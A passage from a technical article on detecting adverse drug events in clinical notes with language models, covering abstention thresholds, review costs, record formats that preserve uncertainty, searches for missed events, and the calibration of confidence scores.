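The sensitivity figures cover only the charts that the model decided. The model abstained on 38% of the patients who had glioblastoma and found 96% of the rest, which is about 60% of all the real cases. If people read every undetermined chart correctly, the combined system finds about 98%. If nobody reads them, it finds far fewer than the single-threshold model, which found 94% without human review.

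A low overall abstention rate can hide the same problem when the condition is uncommon. In another of the study's tasks, finding a particular operation for rectal cancer, the model abstained on only 10% of all charts but on 32% of those that described the operation. Adverse events are often rare too, so a small number of abstentions may contain a large share of the events.

The survey told respondents that manual review would always be right, but when Swaminathan and colleagues examined eight of the study's apparent false positives for rectal cancer, four were mistakes by the people who had labelled the charts.

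The same team later varied the costs for models that looked for depression in 1,563 clinical notes. Depending on the costs, the models abstained on between 0% and 97% of the notes. Their total cost ranged from 58% lower to 9% higher than that of models that could not abstain.

### When nobody reads the abstained cases

Cook, Weir and Humphreys (2025) used abstention to improve precision in *Improving police recorded crime data for domestic violence and abuse through natural language processing*. They trained models on officers' notes from one UK force, averaging 46 words each, to identify whether the suspect was the victim's former partner, current partner or relative. The better model, a small language model called DistilBERT, gave each answer a confidence score. The researchers withheld the least confident answers until the model was deciding 60% of cases.

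Precision for current partners, the hardest group, rose from 73% to 91%. It rose from 85% to 92% for former partners and from 93% to 96% for relatives. The model had stopped guessing the relationship from notes such as "her partner, who she used to live with". Avoiding such guesses was a sensible aim, since the wrong relationship in a file could mislead the people trying to protect the victim.

Cook and colleagues give recall only for the models that answered every time. Their precision figures imply that the abstaining model correctly classified between 55% and 58% of all cases, compared with about 82% when it had to answer. They suggest sending the 40% it left undecided to experts. Even if no expert reviews an undecided case, it stays in the police file with one field blank, and anyone who opens the file can see the gap. When a model neither records nor flags an adverse event, people reading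 its output can't see that anything is missing.

The danger in drug safety is that raising the threshold for recording events improves precision whether or not anyone reads the passages that fall below it. In the earlier example, 1,000 passages contained 100 real events, of which the model recorded 80, flagged 15 and missed 5. If an overloaded team stops reading the flagged passages, omissions rise from 5 to 20. Precision among the recorded events stays at 89%, so a team that watches only precision would not notice the extra omissions.

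Before setting costs, it helps to ask what will happen to each group of passages. *Cost sensitive hierarchical document classification to triage PubMed abstracts for manual curation* describes a classifier that sorted research abstracts by topic for the Immune Epitope Database. No human reviewed the abstracts sorted into low-priority topics, so an important paper put there by mistake was lost. The curators set a cost of 0.2 for confusing two low-priority topics and 1 for confusing two high-priority ones. They used the full table of costs to make the classifier less likely to put a high-priority abstract in a low-priority topic.

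### Who should set the costs

The people who build the model can calculate the thresholds, but safety physicians and the analysts who search for signals are better placed to judge the harm a missing report can do, and reviewers know how long a check takes. Patients bear most of the harm from a missed reaction, while the company pays for the reviews, so a manager with a review budget to protect should not set the costs alone. The costs help determine which doubtful passages a person reads, but once someone recognises a reportable event, the law requires the company to report it regardless of those costs.

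Franc and colleagues note that it is hard to assign a cost to abstention when errors and reviews come in different units, such as injuries and minutes. The regret survey avoids this problem by expressing every cost in reviews. For the note, the question might be "How many notes would you read to avoid missing one liver reaction like this?" An answer of 100 notes means a cost of 100.

People will give different answers. In the glioblastoma survey, replies about false negatives ranged from 3 charts to 15, which would put the lower threshold between 0.33 and 0.07. Averaging the answers hides that disagreement, and dropping an outlier is riskier in drug safety because the person with the extreme answer may have seen a harm that the others have not. A team can avoid some argument by checking which decisions would change. For example, all three decisions in the note stay the same for any missed-event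 cost between 4 and 250.

The cost of an error also varies from case to case. In Elkan's example of card fraud, the cost of approving a fraudulent payment is the size of the payment. For adverse events, the cost depends on how serious the event is. In the table, a false alarm always costs 5 and a review always costs 1.

| Possible event | Cost of missing it | Leave out below | With no reviewer, record above |
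|---|---|---|---|
| Liver failure | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Raised liver tests | 100 | 0.01 | 0.048 |
| Mild rash already on the label | 10 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

The upper threshold is 0.80 in all three rows because it depends only on the costs of a false alarm and a review. But a false report of liver failure may do more damage than one of a rash. If its cost were 20, the upper threshold would rise to 0.95, and reviewers would see more of the possible cases at both ends.

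Vague wording makes it unclear how serious a problem is. "Wasn't right" could mean that the woman was tired, or that she was confused because her liver was failing. Suppose there is a 25% chance of something minor, which would cost 20 to miss, and a 5% chance of something serious, which would cost 1,000. The expected cost of ignoring the remark is 0.25 × 20 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 55, and 50 of that comes from the less likely explanation.

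Setting high costs for missing serious events can also give reviewers too many flags to check. If missing jaundice cost 1,000, the model would flag even "Denies jaundice" at a probability of 0.004, along with many other serious symptoms that doctors routinely record as absent.

### When reviewers' time is fixed

A drug safety team often cannot buy another review for 1 unit, because it has a fixed number of reviewers and they are busy. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) deals with this situation, where the limit is how fast people can process the abstained cases. Chow had already solved a version of it in 1957 by minimising errors for a given rejection rate. Franc and colleagues proved that a fixed penalty for abstaining and a fixed share of cases to decide lead to the same kind of rule. Under this rule, the model calculates each passage's expected loss without review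 and sends the passages with the highest losses to the reviewers.

Suppose five doubtful passages arrive and a reviewer has time for two.

| Probability of a real event | Best choice without review | Expected loss | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Leave out | 2.00 | Leave out |
| 0.05 | Record | 4.75 | Review |
| 0.30 | Record | 3.50 | Review |
| 0.60 | Record | 2.00 | Record |
| 0.85 | Record | 0.75 | Record |

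The reviewer starts with the 5% passage, rather than the one closest to 50%, because both of the model's options there have a high expected cost. The 60% passage can go into the record unreviewed, since the only risk is a false alarm, which has a fairly low cost. A shortage of reviewers should therefore mostly add doubtful entries to the record, with only a few more omissions among the least likely events. The doubtful entries take up a medical reviewer's time later, so a team that records many of them may have to raise the cost it assigns to a false alarm.

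Leaving flagged passages in a queue does not make up for a shortage of reviewers, because the 15-day reporting period may already have started. The team can use the expected losses to judge how short of reviewers it is. Two of the three unreviewed passages have an expected loss of 2, and a review would cost 1. If that happens most days, the company's own figures justify paying for more reviews.

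## Designing the output and the search so that doubtful events are recorded

Thresholds apply only to events the model has identified. Before anyone can weigh the husband's remark at a probability of 0.30, the model has to pick it out of the note, and the record needs a place for uncertain events.

### What an empty field can mean

Suppose a form has the field "Adverse drug reaction: yes or no?" and the doctor wrote "?drug vs viral", which fits neither answer. If the model chooses "no" because nobody has shown that a drug was the cause, the record omits the liver result and looks like that of a patient with nothing wrong.

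Leaving out the entry has the same effect. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Framework for Adverse Drug Event Identification Using Large Language Models*, had three language models search Chinese hospital notes and list the sentence, drugs and reactions for each event. A model that found nothing returned an empty list. Ludwig, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Language Model for Extracting Post-marketing Adverse Drug Events*, ran a similar search on notes from the University of California, San Francisco. There, a note without events produced only two identification numbers. At least four situations can lie behind such a result:

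| What happened | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| The text rules the event out | "Absent", with the words that rule it out |
| The text does not mention the event | "Not stated" |
| The model noticed something but found it too doubtful | "Possible" or "unclear", with a flag |
| The model never processed the passage | An error message, followed by another attempt |

An empty field does not by itself show that the patient did not have the event. *Confident but unsupported*, a paper on using language models to assess drug-induced liver injury, warns that a model can present a lack of retrieved evidence as reassurance. A person reading an empty field can make the same mistake.

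The final version of Ludwig and colleagues' system found no event in 84% of notes. Most of those results were probably right, since most notes describe no drug reaction. But the system missed about 16% of the events that an expert found in a sample. If a missed event was the only one in its note, the output looked the same as the output for a note with no events.

### A record with room for doubt

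A better record has a separate entry for each possible event. Each entry holds what the labelling instruction already asks for: source words, status, time, person, suspected causes and follow-up question. It also needs:

- A further status, "not stated".
- The position of the source words in the document.
- Reason for doubt: for example, a hedge, vague wording or a poor scan.
- Competing readings: everything the passage could reasonably mean.

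The team should reserve "not stated" for a fixed set of questions that affect reporting, such as whether the patient went into hospital, because no model can list every illness missing from a note. The doctor's note does not mention a hospital stay, so a yes/no field would probably contain "no". That could make a serious case look routine and cause the company to miss the 15-day deadline.

| Words in the note | Poor record | Good record |
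|---|---|---|
| "LFTs 3x normal today, ?drug vs viral" | Drug reaction: no | Abnormal liver tests: present. Doubt: cause only. Readings: drug A, drug B or a virus. Ask: which tests were high, and has anyone tested for viral hepatitis? |
| "Rash last yr with penicillin" | Allergy: penicillin | Rash: present, last year, in medical history. Doubt: "with" may describe only the timing |
| "Denies jaundice" | Jaundice: no | Jaundice: absent |
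| "Husband says she 'wasn't right' Tuesday" | Blank | Unspecified problem: unclear. Doubt: vague wording. Readings: an early sign of liver trouble, or something unrelated. Ask: what happened, and had she started drug B? |
| No mention of a hospital | Hospital stay: no | Hospital stay: not stated. Ask: was she admitted? |

Anyone reading the poor record would see a woman with a penicillin allergy and no current problem.

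Copying the source words makes two simple checks possible. A program can confirm that each quotation appears in the note, which exposes invented ones. It can also display only the text that the model didn't quote, which would include the husband's remark if the model had overlooked it.

Ludwig and colleagues included the source phrases from the start and found them very useful when checking entries by hand. Their other fields offered fewer ways to record doubt. Two fields graded certainty about the cause, but the field for whether the event had happened allowed only yes or no. The first five versions also asked for the one medication most likely responsible, which would force a choice between drug A and drug B.

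Regulators need to know the specific drug, so the researchers told the model to exclude any event for which the note gave only a class of drug. The demand for complete data is reasonable, but it led to the omission of a patient who had taken an unnamed muscle relaxant, overslept and missed the morning's medicines. If the model had flagged the event instead, someone could have phoned to ask for the drug's name.

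*Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* (Zitu, Owen and colleagues, 2025) recommends that an alert to a clinician contain the drug, event, timing and severity, a short piece of evidence, a confidence band and a suggested next step. For ambiguous text, recording the reason for doubt is more useful than giving a confidence band, because the reviewer can use the reason to decide what to do next.

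Longer records can take too long to generate. Ludwig and colleagues asked one model for about 20 fields per event, and it often failed to finish within a time limit of roughly two minutes. The failures were most common in notes with the most events, where losing the output does the most damage. The researchers solved this by splitting the work into two calls. The first found the events and copied the evidence, and the second filled in the remaining fields.

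At first, the second call skipped some of the events from the first call. Adding a sentence to the prompt that required all of them fixed this. A program that compares the number of events going into and coming out of the second call would be safer, because it would still work if the model didn't follow the instruction.

### How later steps lose the doubt

Drug safety databases usually store events as terms from MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. Standard terms let an analyst count "joint aches" and "arthralgia" together. But a term names a condition and can't record doubt about it, so "?hepatitis" becomes "Hepatitis". The husband's remark "wasn't right" fits no term well, so a coder may choose "Malaise", which is a guess at what he meant, or leave the remark out.

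In a sample record from Ludwig and colleagues, the code hides a conflict in the source note. The note mentioned an earlier reaction to lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, in two places, once as "perioral" numbness (around the mouth) and once as "periorbital" numbness (around the eye). The model entered the first, coded it as "Oral hypoesthesia" and rated the drug as a certain cause. The conflict is visible only in the phrases copied from the note. The model also assigned the reaction to the present illness, although its own explanation placed the reaction in the past.

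The code should therefore appear alongside the status and the source words, and every later system should keep all three. The extraction model need not choose the code. Ludwig and colleagues added a MedDRA field mainly to test whether the model could fill it, because regulators often do their own coding.

Doubt can also be lost when software writes the narrative. Hakim and colleagues had drug safety experts review 210 English narratives written by their system's language model. The experts found contradictions in 41% of the narratives but only 14% of the source texts. About two-thirds of the narratives had a missing or incorrect adverse event or outcome (the study gives both 66% and 71%), and missing information about causes was among the most common other errors. The model was small and older than the current generation, so a system built today would probably have lower error rates. But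 a reviewer who reads the narrative instead of the source could still miss a doubtful event. As a precaution, a program can check that every "possible" or "unclear" entry appears in the narrative with its original wording.

### Text that never reaches the model

Filtering notes by length can remove events before the search begins. Ludwig and colleagues excluded notes of 256 characters or fewer to avoid spending money on notes with no real content. The doctor's note has about 175 characters, so this filter would have removed it, along with the liver result.

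An extraction model can miss doubtful events when a note exceeds its input limit. In *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events*, Katz and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 1,085 notes from family practices in Manitoba, Canada, under four standard headings, ending with the doctor's assessment and plan. This generally helped the programs that then looked for adverse events. But some of those programs could read only the first 512 tokens, or word fragments, so they missed the end of longer notes, where the doctor is most likely to write "?drug". Fewer than 1% of the original notes exceeded the limit, compared with 26% of the rewritten ones.

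Hakim and colleagues' document-distance check can also keep text from the model. It works in three steps:

1. A language model converts each word fragment of a new document into a list of numbers, and the program averages these lists into one for the whole document.
2. The program measures the distance between this list and those of the most similar case reports in the training data.
3. If the distance exceeds a chosen threshold, the program treats the document as unlikely to be a case report.

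The researchers tested whether distance from the training data could separate 80 genuine reports from 25 other texts, including 14 Wikipedia articles and seven fake case reports. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was 0.80, meaning that a randomly chosen outside text had an 80% chance of being further from the training data than a randomly chosen genuine report. In the other 20% of comparisons, the genuine report was further away. The measure is accurate enough to decide which documents a person should look at first, but far too inaccurate to justify discarding any.

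For all these losses, the record needs a processing log that shows which passages the model received, which a filter or length limit removed, and whether the run finished.

### Why a confidence score cannot reveal an omission

A language model can attach a probability to each event it lists, but an event it never lists has no score. In effect, the model has already applied its own threshold, which the team did not choose and cannot inspect. A team may set its lower threshold at 0.01 and still lose an event that the model would have rated at 0.30 if prompted about it.

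Hakim and colleagues tested a score based on token entropy. Before a model writes each fragment, it assigns a probability to every possible next one, and entropy measures how widely those probabilities spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If four fragments are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one is 97% likely and another has the remaining 3%, it is about 0.2 bits. The researchers highlighted the fragments with the highest entropy for reviewers and averaged the values to score each narrative.

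Narratives that experts judged clinically accurate had higher entropy, on average, than inaccurate ones (p = 0.003 after correction for multiple tests). Sending the high-entropy narratives to reviewers would therefore have tended to give them the accurate ones. Hakim and colleagues suggest that the model may be overconfident in the cases it gets wrong. Omissions could also lower the entropy of inaccurate narratives, because a model that leaves out a difficult passage has only the easier text to write.

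Because the highlighting marks the most uncertain tenth of each text, it covers as much of a perfect narrative as of a poor one. It also cannot show that a sentence is missing.

### How many events current systems miss

Ludwig and colleagues went through six versions of their system, and the sequence shows how easily a team can overlook omissions.

| Version | Main change | Result |
|---|---|---|
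| 1 | GPT-4o, with about 80 notes per call | 67% of entries correct; 0.06 events per note |
| 2 | Instructions naming the errors to avoid | 95% correct, at best |
| 3 | One note per call | 3.73 events per note; 49% correct on a new set of notes |
| 4 | Model marks its own likely errors and a program deletes them | 65% correct |
| 5 | o1, a reasoning model, replaces GPT-4o | 98% correct; frequent time-outs |
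| 6 | Two calls per note | 94% correct; 84% of events found |

Version 2 had a precision of 95%, but it found only five events in a block of 80 notes, while version 3 listed 224 from 60 of the same notes. Many of the 224 were probably wrong. On the new notes, a fifth of version 3's entries were side effects that a leaflet or instruction had only warned about. But even if only half of the 224 were real, version 2 had missed more than 100 events. The researchers suspected that GPT-4o kept its answers to a page or two, however much text it received. They measured recall only for the final version.

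Version 5 shows that a model can find more events without producing more false alarms. With the same notes and instructions as version 4, the newer model produced 54 correct entries instead of 51, and only one incorrect entry.

Recall figures from different studies are hard to compare because the studies count different things. Ma and colleagues counted a note as found if the model's answer matched the reference on at least one drug or reaction. By that measure, their best setup found 94% of the notes with events in a sample of routine records. When the model had to get every sentence, drug and reaction right, the figure fell to 55%. Among the partly correct answers they examined, the most common fault was a missing reaction. In one note, the missing reaction was a rise in liver enzymes, much like the result in the doctor's note.

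Katz and colleagues tried to extract pairs consisting of a drug and the symptom it had caused. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which treats the two as equally important:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Under relaxed matching, which requires only that the model's words overlap with the annotators', the average F1 was 0.455 on notes already known to contain an event. It fell to 0.338 when a classifier had to find those notes first, because the classifier missed 26% of them. Recall matters more for drug safety, and the published counts imply that the system missed 38% of pairs without the classifier and about 51% with it.

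| System | What counts as found | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ludwig and colleagues, version 6 | An event | 16% |
| Ma and colleagues, best setup | A note, with at least one drug or reaction right | 6% |
| Ma and colleagues, best setup | A note, with every detail right | 45% |
| Katz and colleagues, classifier with highest recall | A note | 24% |
| Katz and colleagues, notes known to contain an event | A drug–symptom pair | 38% |
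| Katz and colleagues, after the classifier | A drug–symptom pair | About 51% |

Miss rates in earlier work span a similar range. Zitu and colleagues describe a GPT-4o system for identifying side effects of cancer immunotherapy that missed 12% to 26% of cases at three institutions, and another system that missed about 5% of severe cases.

All these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones probably miss less. Katz and colleagues' extraction programs were also much smaller than the models a company would choose today. But the reference labels probably make omissions look rarer than they are. Ma and colleagues' annotators began with a list of events suggested by another language model, so they could more easily overlook an event missing from that list. None of the systems in the table could flag a doubtful passage, so their capture rate equals their recall.

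In Katz and colleagues' study, on notes known to contain events, the program had found both the drug and the symptom in 96% of the pairs it missed, but had not connected them. Recording the symptom and every drug, and leaving a medical reviewer to make the connection, would preserve those events. This suits case reports, where the reporter already suspects a medicine. In ordinary medical notes, it would also capture every symptom of the illnesses being treated, so a team searching an archive would need a further filter.

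Ranking possible causes is a riskier kind of filter. One of Katz and colleagues' systems listed the likely causes of each symptom and passed only the top two to the next step. When a patient on amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, had swelling, the model consistently ranked heart failure and kidney problems above the drug. To favour recall, the system marked a note as positive if any symptom in it was attributed to a drug. It still had the lowest recall of the nine approaches, at 58%, because the last step could not restore a cause that an earlier step had removed.

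### Searching again for what is missing

Since the first list cannot reveal its own gaps, the team needs another way of going through the text. Four methods are practical:

| Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about each sentence | Every sentence gets an answer | Many calls; clues may lie in other sentences |
| Dictionary sweep | Cheap, and unlike a language model in its errors | Misses misspellings and vague wording |
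| Second pass for omissions | Can find events described in any words | May repeat the first pass's mistakes |
| Union of several runs or models | Keeps an event that any one of them finds | Shared blind spots; more false alarms |

Sentence-by-sentence questioning means showing the model the whole note, marking one sentence and asking whether it could describe harm to a patient. The doctor's note would need five such questions. The model would then have to give an answer about the husband's remark, and if it answered "no", the team could compare the score for that answer with its threshold. Ludwig and colleagues' move from 80 notes per call to one suggests that narrower tasks can uncover many more events, although they did not test single sentences. The model must see the surrounding text because the drugs are named in the first sentence, not beside "wasn't right".

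A dictionary sweep searches the source for known drug and event terms and flags any that are missing from the record. Hakim and colleagues' mismatch check, which used a company list of drug names and about 28,000 MedDRA terms, also flagged terms in the record that were missing from the source. In a random sample of 20 cases, it caught every drug name that the model had invented. That is encouraging, but the sample was small and the test covered invented names rather than omissions.

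The check worked less well for events. Many event terms had no match even when a person had done the translation, possibly because people describe symptoms in ordinary words. The check could also miss a misspelt drug name if the correct spelling appeared elsewhere in the same text. An event sweep could fail in a similar way. If the doctor had added "new rash today", a program searching only for the word "rash" would find last year's rash in the record and flag nothing. The sweep therefore has to match each mention separately. Even then, it would miss "wasn't right", which no medical dictionary is likely to contain.

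In a second pass for omissions, the model receives the note and the finished record and has to list any possible harm that the record lacks. The self-check in Ludwig and colleagues' version 4 marked 81 of 108 incorrect entries for deletion, but it could not add a missing event. The second call in version 6 could not do so either, because its instructions were to assume that the first call's events were correct and add details. It also did not run if the first call had found nothing. A pass for omissions should start with the notes in which the first call found nothing, even though these are most of the notes and the extra calls cost money.

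The union of several searches keeps every event that at least one of them finds. If each search finds a share r of the events and their misses are independent, n searches together find

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If each search finds 84% of events, close to Ludwig and colleagues' result, and misses are independent, two searches would find 97.4% of events and three would find 99.6%. But misses are rarely independent. For example, 10 of every 100 events might have wording that none of the searches can recognise, while each search finds 84 of the other 90 and misses a different random six.

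| Searches | Found if misses are independent | Found with 10% shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| 2 | 97.4% | 89.6% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 90.0% |

Runs after the second search add almost nothing. Rerunning the same model is especially likely to repeat its mistakes, as happened in the five runs of the causality study by Ha and colleagues.

Different models can also make the same errors. All three of Ma and colleagues' models were wrong on the same 15 of 2,510 notes. Twelve of these errors were false alarms. In the other three notes, the models missed an event that was described in hedged wording, such as "suspected diuretic-related". With the best prompt, which supplied similar past cases as examples, each model missed between 4% and 8% of the notes with events. If those misses were independent, all three models would be expected to miss the same note in about 0.2 of the 1,228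 notes with events, but the study lists three. Ma and colleagues report that supplying past cases corrected the shared errors. However, the error counts are too low to have come from the prompts without those cases, so the improvement needs a separate test.

A useful union therefore combines methods that fail for different reasons, such as a language model, a dictionary search and a list of hedging phrases. A simple search for "?", "suspected" and "possible" would have found at least two of the three events that Ma and colleagues' models missed.

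Combining the results of several searches also combines their false alarms, so an event that only one search finds should usually go to a reviewer instead of straight into the record. If missing an event is 100 times as bad as doing a review, an extra search is worthwhile when at least one in 100 of its new flags is real. Incoming case reports should easily meet that standard, but a whole archive of medical notes may not. Katz and colleagues calculated that if fewer than one note in 1,000 described an adverse event, their best-balanced classifier would flag about 14,300 notes wrongly for every 74 it flagged correctly. That is roughly one real event in 194 flags, which is below the one in 100 needed to justify the reviews.

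## Scoring confidence and bounding the share of missed events

The thresholds of 0.01 and 0.80 make sense only if the scores behave like probabilities, so that about one in 100 passages scored 0.01 describes a real event. Language models don't reliably produce such scores, so a team has to derive a score from the model's output and compare it with labelled notes. The team can also set the lower threshold by counting missed events, which works even if the scores are poor probabilities.

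Most research on confidence is about whether a value the model extracted is correct. To catch omissions, a team also needs scores for passages where the model answers "no event". If a model is 95% sure that the husband's remark describes no event, the probability of an event is 5%, and the remark needs a flag.

### Where a score can come from

One source is the probability that the model gives to each possible next token. When the model answers whether a marked sentence could describe harm, the team can compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no":

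p = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.24 and "no" has 0.56, with the rest spread over other words, p is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.56) = 0.30. In *VERGE*, Hooman et al. (2026) used this kind of comparison to pick out 571 doubtful "no" answers about symptoms in clinical notes, and 53 of them were real misses. That rate, about one in 11, is well above the one in 100 at which a review is worthwhile.

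For an answer of several tokens, the simplest score is the average token probability, but this can stay high even when one token is doubtful. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (Shrestha and Kim, 2026) uses the geometric mean, which drops further when a single token is improbable. *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports* (Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues, 2026) uses only the least certain token, taking the gap between its two most likely options.

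Token probabilities reflect how sure the model is of its wording, given the text it received. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, notes that a model can copy a scanning error with high confidence. If a poor scan turned "new rash" into "no rash", the model would be right to answer "no" confidently based on that text, but it would miss the event. Many commercial services also don't reveal token probabilities (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026, *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*).

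Any model can state its confidence as a number, but the numbers are coarse. When Merdjanovska and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to classify sentences from film reviews, it used only eight confidence values. It gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers and never went above 98%. If those had been "no" answers about adverse events, the lowest event probability would have been 2%, so a threshold of 1% would have flagged every passage. The researchers got at least 630 distinct values by averaging over all the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities, but this again requires access to token probabilities.

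Stated confidence also tends to be too high. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested models on clinical cases with missing information. A Llama model's stated confidence averaged 0.970, while its token probabilities gave 0.280.

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its answers, and count how often it answers "yes". Five runs can only give multiples of 20%. If the model would answer "yes" to a passage 10% of the time, there is a 59% chance that all five answers will be "no". Telling 0% from 1% takes at least 100 runs per passage. Even then, a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

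Semantic entropy refines this method for free-text answers. A program groups the answers by meaning, so that "felt sick" and "was unwell" count as one, and calculates the entropy across the groups. This adds little for yes/no questions, which have only two possible answers. Kumar also considers it unsuitable for extracting fields, where the exact value matters. It might help with the husband's remark, if the model's interpretations ranged from tiredness to confusion. But it can't detect a mistake that the model makes consistently. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 (0.5 is chance) for semantic entropy on questions about common misconceptions, because the models stated many of the misconceptions confidently.

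A team with enough labelled examples can train a separate classifier to predict whether an extraction is right. Kumar, who works for a company that processes financial documents, built one that combines 40 signals, including token probabilities, the legibility of the scan and whether two calls to the same model agree. One call fills in every field of a form and tends to invent values for fields missing from the document. The other lists whatever the document contains and tends to miss details that don't stand out. When the two disagree, the extraction is less likely to be right.

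A probe is a classifier that reads the model's internal activity. On the misconception questions, probes reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.92. Probes need access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't offer. *Reverse Probing* (2026) applied probes to unsupported words in clinical text, and notes that its high AUROC partly reflects how rare such words were, at 2% to 7% of the total. It also suggests that biomedical training may make a model more confident about medical content and so weaken the warning signs.

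Classifiers and probes also inherit any gaps in their labels, such as vague remarks that the annotators overlooked.

### Errors that come with high confidence

A confidence score can catch an error only if the model was less sure than usual. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* (Alshamlan, 2026) shows how many errors a score can miss, though for images rather than text. A model classified 1,000 brain scans by tumour type, or as tumour-free, and got 34 wrong. The system withheld any prediction with confidence below 0.6 or entropy above 1.0. This removed 18 predictions, 12 of them wrong, so 22 errors remained.

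The withheld predictions were well chosen, since two-thirds of them were errors, compared with about 2% of the rest. But even if all 18 had been errors, another 16 would have got through. A stricter rule might have caught more, but the study can't show how many because it tested only one pair of thresholds and didn't keep the scores of individual cases. It also didn't document which data the thresholds came from. All but one of the 34 errors confused one type of tumour with another, so most were not omissions.

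The evidence from text is similar. Aguirre-Chavez and colleagues had a language model read radiology reports on 1,077 heart vessels and grade how narrow each one was. The model disagreed with radiologists' labels on 110 vessels. When the researchers treated about half of all the vessels as uncertain, 41 of the 110 errors were still in the confident half. Their best confidence score alone predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.58. The severity of the narrowing, the amount of calcium and the identity of the vessel together reached 0.805, and adding the confidence score raised this to 0.862. A drug safety team could also combine the score with features that make a note hard to read, such as its length or the number of drugs.

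Confidence in an extraction also doesn't measure whether the source is right. For 42 vessels, the model's reading of the report conflicted with a later, more reliable examination, but the model had read the report correctly for 38 of them. A model can correctly assign high confidence to "Denies jaundice" because the doctor wrote it, even if the patient's eyes are yellow.

### Measuring and correcting calibration

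The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event is real and 0 if it is not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A score of 0.30 for the husband's remark would add 0.49 to the sum if the event is real and 0.09 if it isn't, and a lower sum is better.

Expected calibration error, often shortened to ECE, compares groups of cases. The team sorts the cases into bins by score, finds the gap between the average score and the share of real events in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more cases:

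ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |average score in bin − share of real events in bin|

If a bin has an average score of 0.10 and 40 of its 200 passages contain an event, its gap is 0.10.

A language model's confidence can differ greatly from its accuracy. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested six models on tasks such as finding names in text and filling in structured records. Average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while the error rate ranged from 3% to 80%.

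Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a score separates right answers from wrong ones. Kumar compared several scores on 267 invoice fields, of which the model had got about a quarter wrong:

| Score | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.705 | 0.245 |
| Stated confidence | 0.692 | 0.163 |
| Agreement between five runs | 0.744 | 0.075 |
| Separate classifier | 0.928 | 0.199 |
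| Separate classifier, recalibrated | 0.926 | 0.034 |

Agreement between runs was better calibrated than the raw classifier but much worse at identifying errors. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on invoices from the same collection. Its AUROC on receipts, without retraining, was 0.858.

Recalibration replaces each score with the frequency of events observed at that score. If 6% of the labelled passages with scores around 0.02 contain an event, the recalibrated score for such passages is 0.06. Kumar used isotonic regression, which fits a series of steps that never go down as the original score goes up. This keeps the cases in the same order, apart from some new ties, so the AUROC hardly changes. It also means recalibration can't correct a confident error, because a real event ranked among the least likely passages will stay there.

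The right correction depends on the type of document. Shrestha and Kim found that GPT-4.1 was underconfident on most sections of FDA drug labels (its accuracy was higher than its confidence scores) but overconfident on radiology reports. A correction learned from the drug labels would have made the radiology scores worse. Recalibrating separately for doctors' letters, patients' emails and scanned forms makes sense if there are enough examples of each.

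The correction also goes out of date when the model changes. In *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes*, further training raised a model's F1 from 0.819 to 0.986 while its average confidence stayed at 0.84, so it became underconfident. A team should recalibrate after any retraining, even if the training rewards calibrated confidence.

### Why a good average can hide bad scores near 0.01

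In the brain-scan study, average confidence (0.964) nearly matched accuracy (0.966), yet 22 confident errors went through. A model can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for some groups of cases. Across more than 110,000 items that Shrestha and Kim extracted from drug labels, the calibration error was 0.018 overall but 0.214 for the section on use in children, which supplied fewer than 2% of the items. In the radiology reports, hedged findings had the worst calibration, with errors of about 0.40 and 0.53 for the two models tested.

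For omissions, the most dangerous place for such an error is just below the lower threshold, where nobody looks. Suppose a model scores 10,000 passages as follows:

| Score | Passages | Average score | Events implied by scores | Actual events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 9,000 | 0.005 | 45 | 180 |
| 0.01 or above | 1,000 | 0.30 | 300 | 300 |

With these two bins, the calibration error is 0.9 × 0.015, or about 0.014, which looks excellent. But the model leaves out 180 of the 480 events. At 100 each, these omissions cost 18,000, while reviewing all 9,000 passages would have cost 9,000. If the scores had been right, the omissions would have cost only 4,500, and leaving the passages out would have been the better choice. The usual ten equal bins would be even less informative, because all scores from 0 to 0.1 would fall into the same bin.

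Checking the scores directly takes a lot of labelled text. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the passages below the threshold contain an event, the team has to read a random sample of 299 of them and find no events. If the true rate were 1%, a sample of that size would contain no events only about 5% of the time. The team needs 473 passages if the sample contains one event, and 628 if it contains two.

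A good model can easily fail such a small test. If the true rate is 0.5%, a sample of 299 passages has a 78% chance of containing at least one event. With 2,000 passages, the team can accept up to 12 events, and the same model would pass about four times in five. Estimating the rate in a narrow band around the threshold is harder still. If that rate is about 1%, measuring it to within half a percentage point takes roughly 1,500 passages from the band.

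Recalibration has the same limit. If the 200 lowest-scoring passages in the calibration data contain no events, isotonic regression gives them all a probability of zero, although the true rate could be as high as 1.5%.

### Setting the threshold by counting misses

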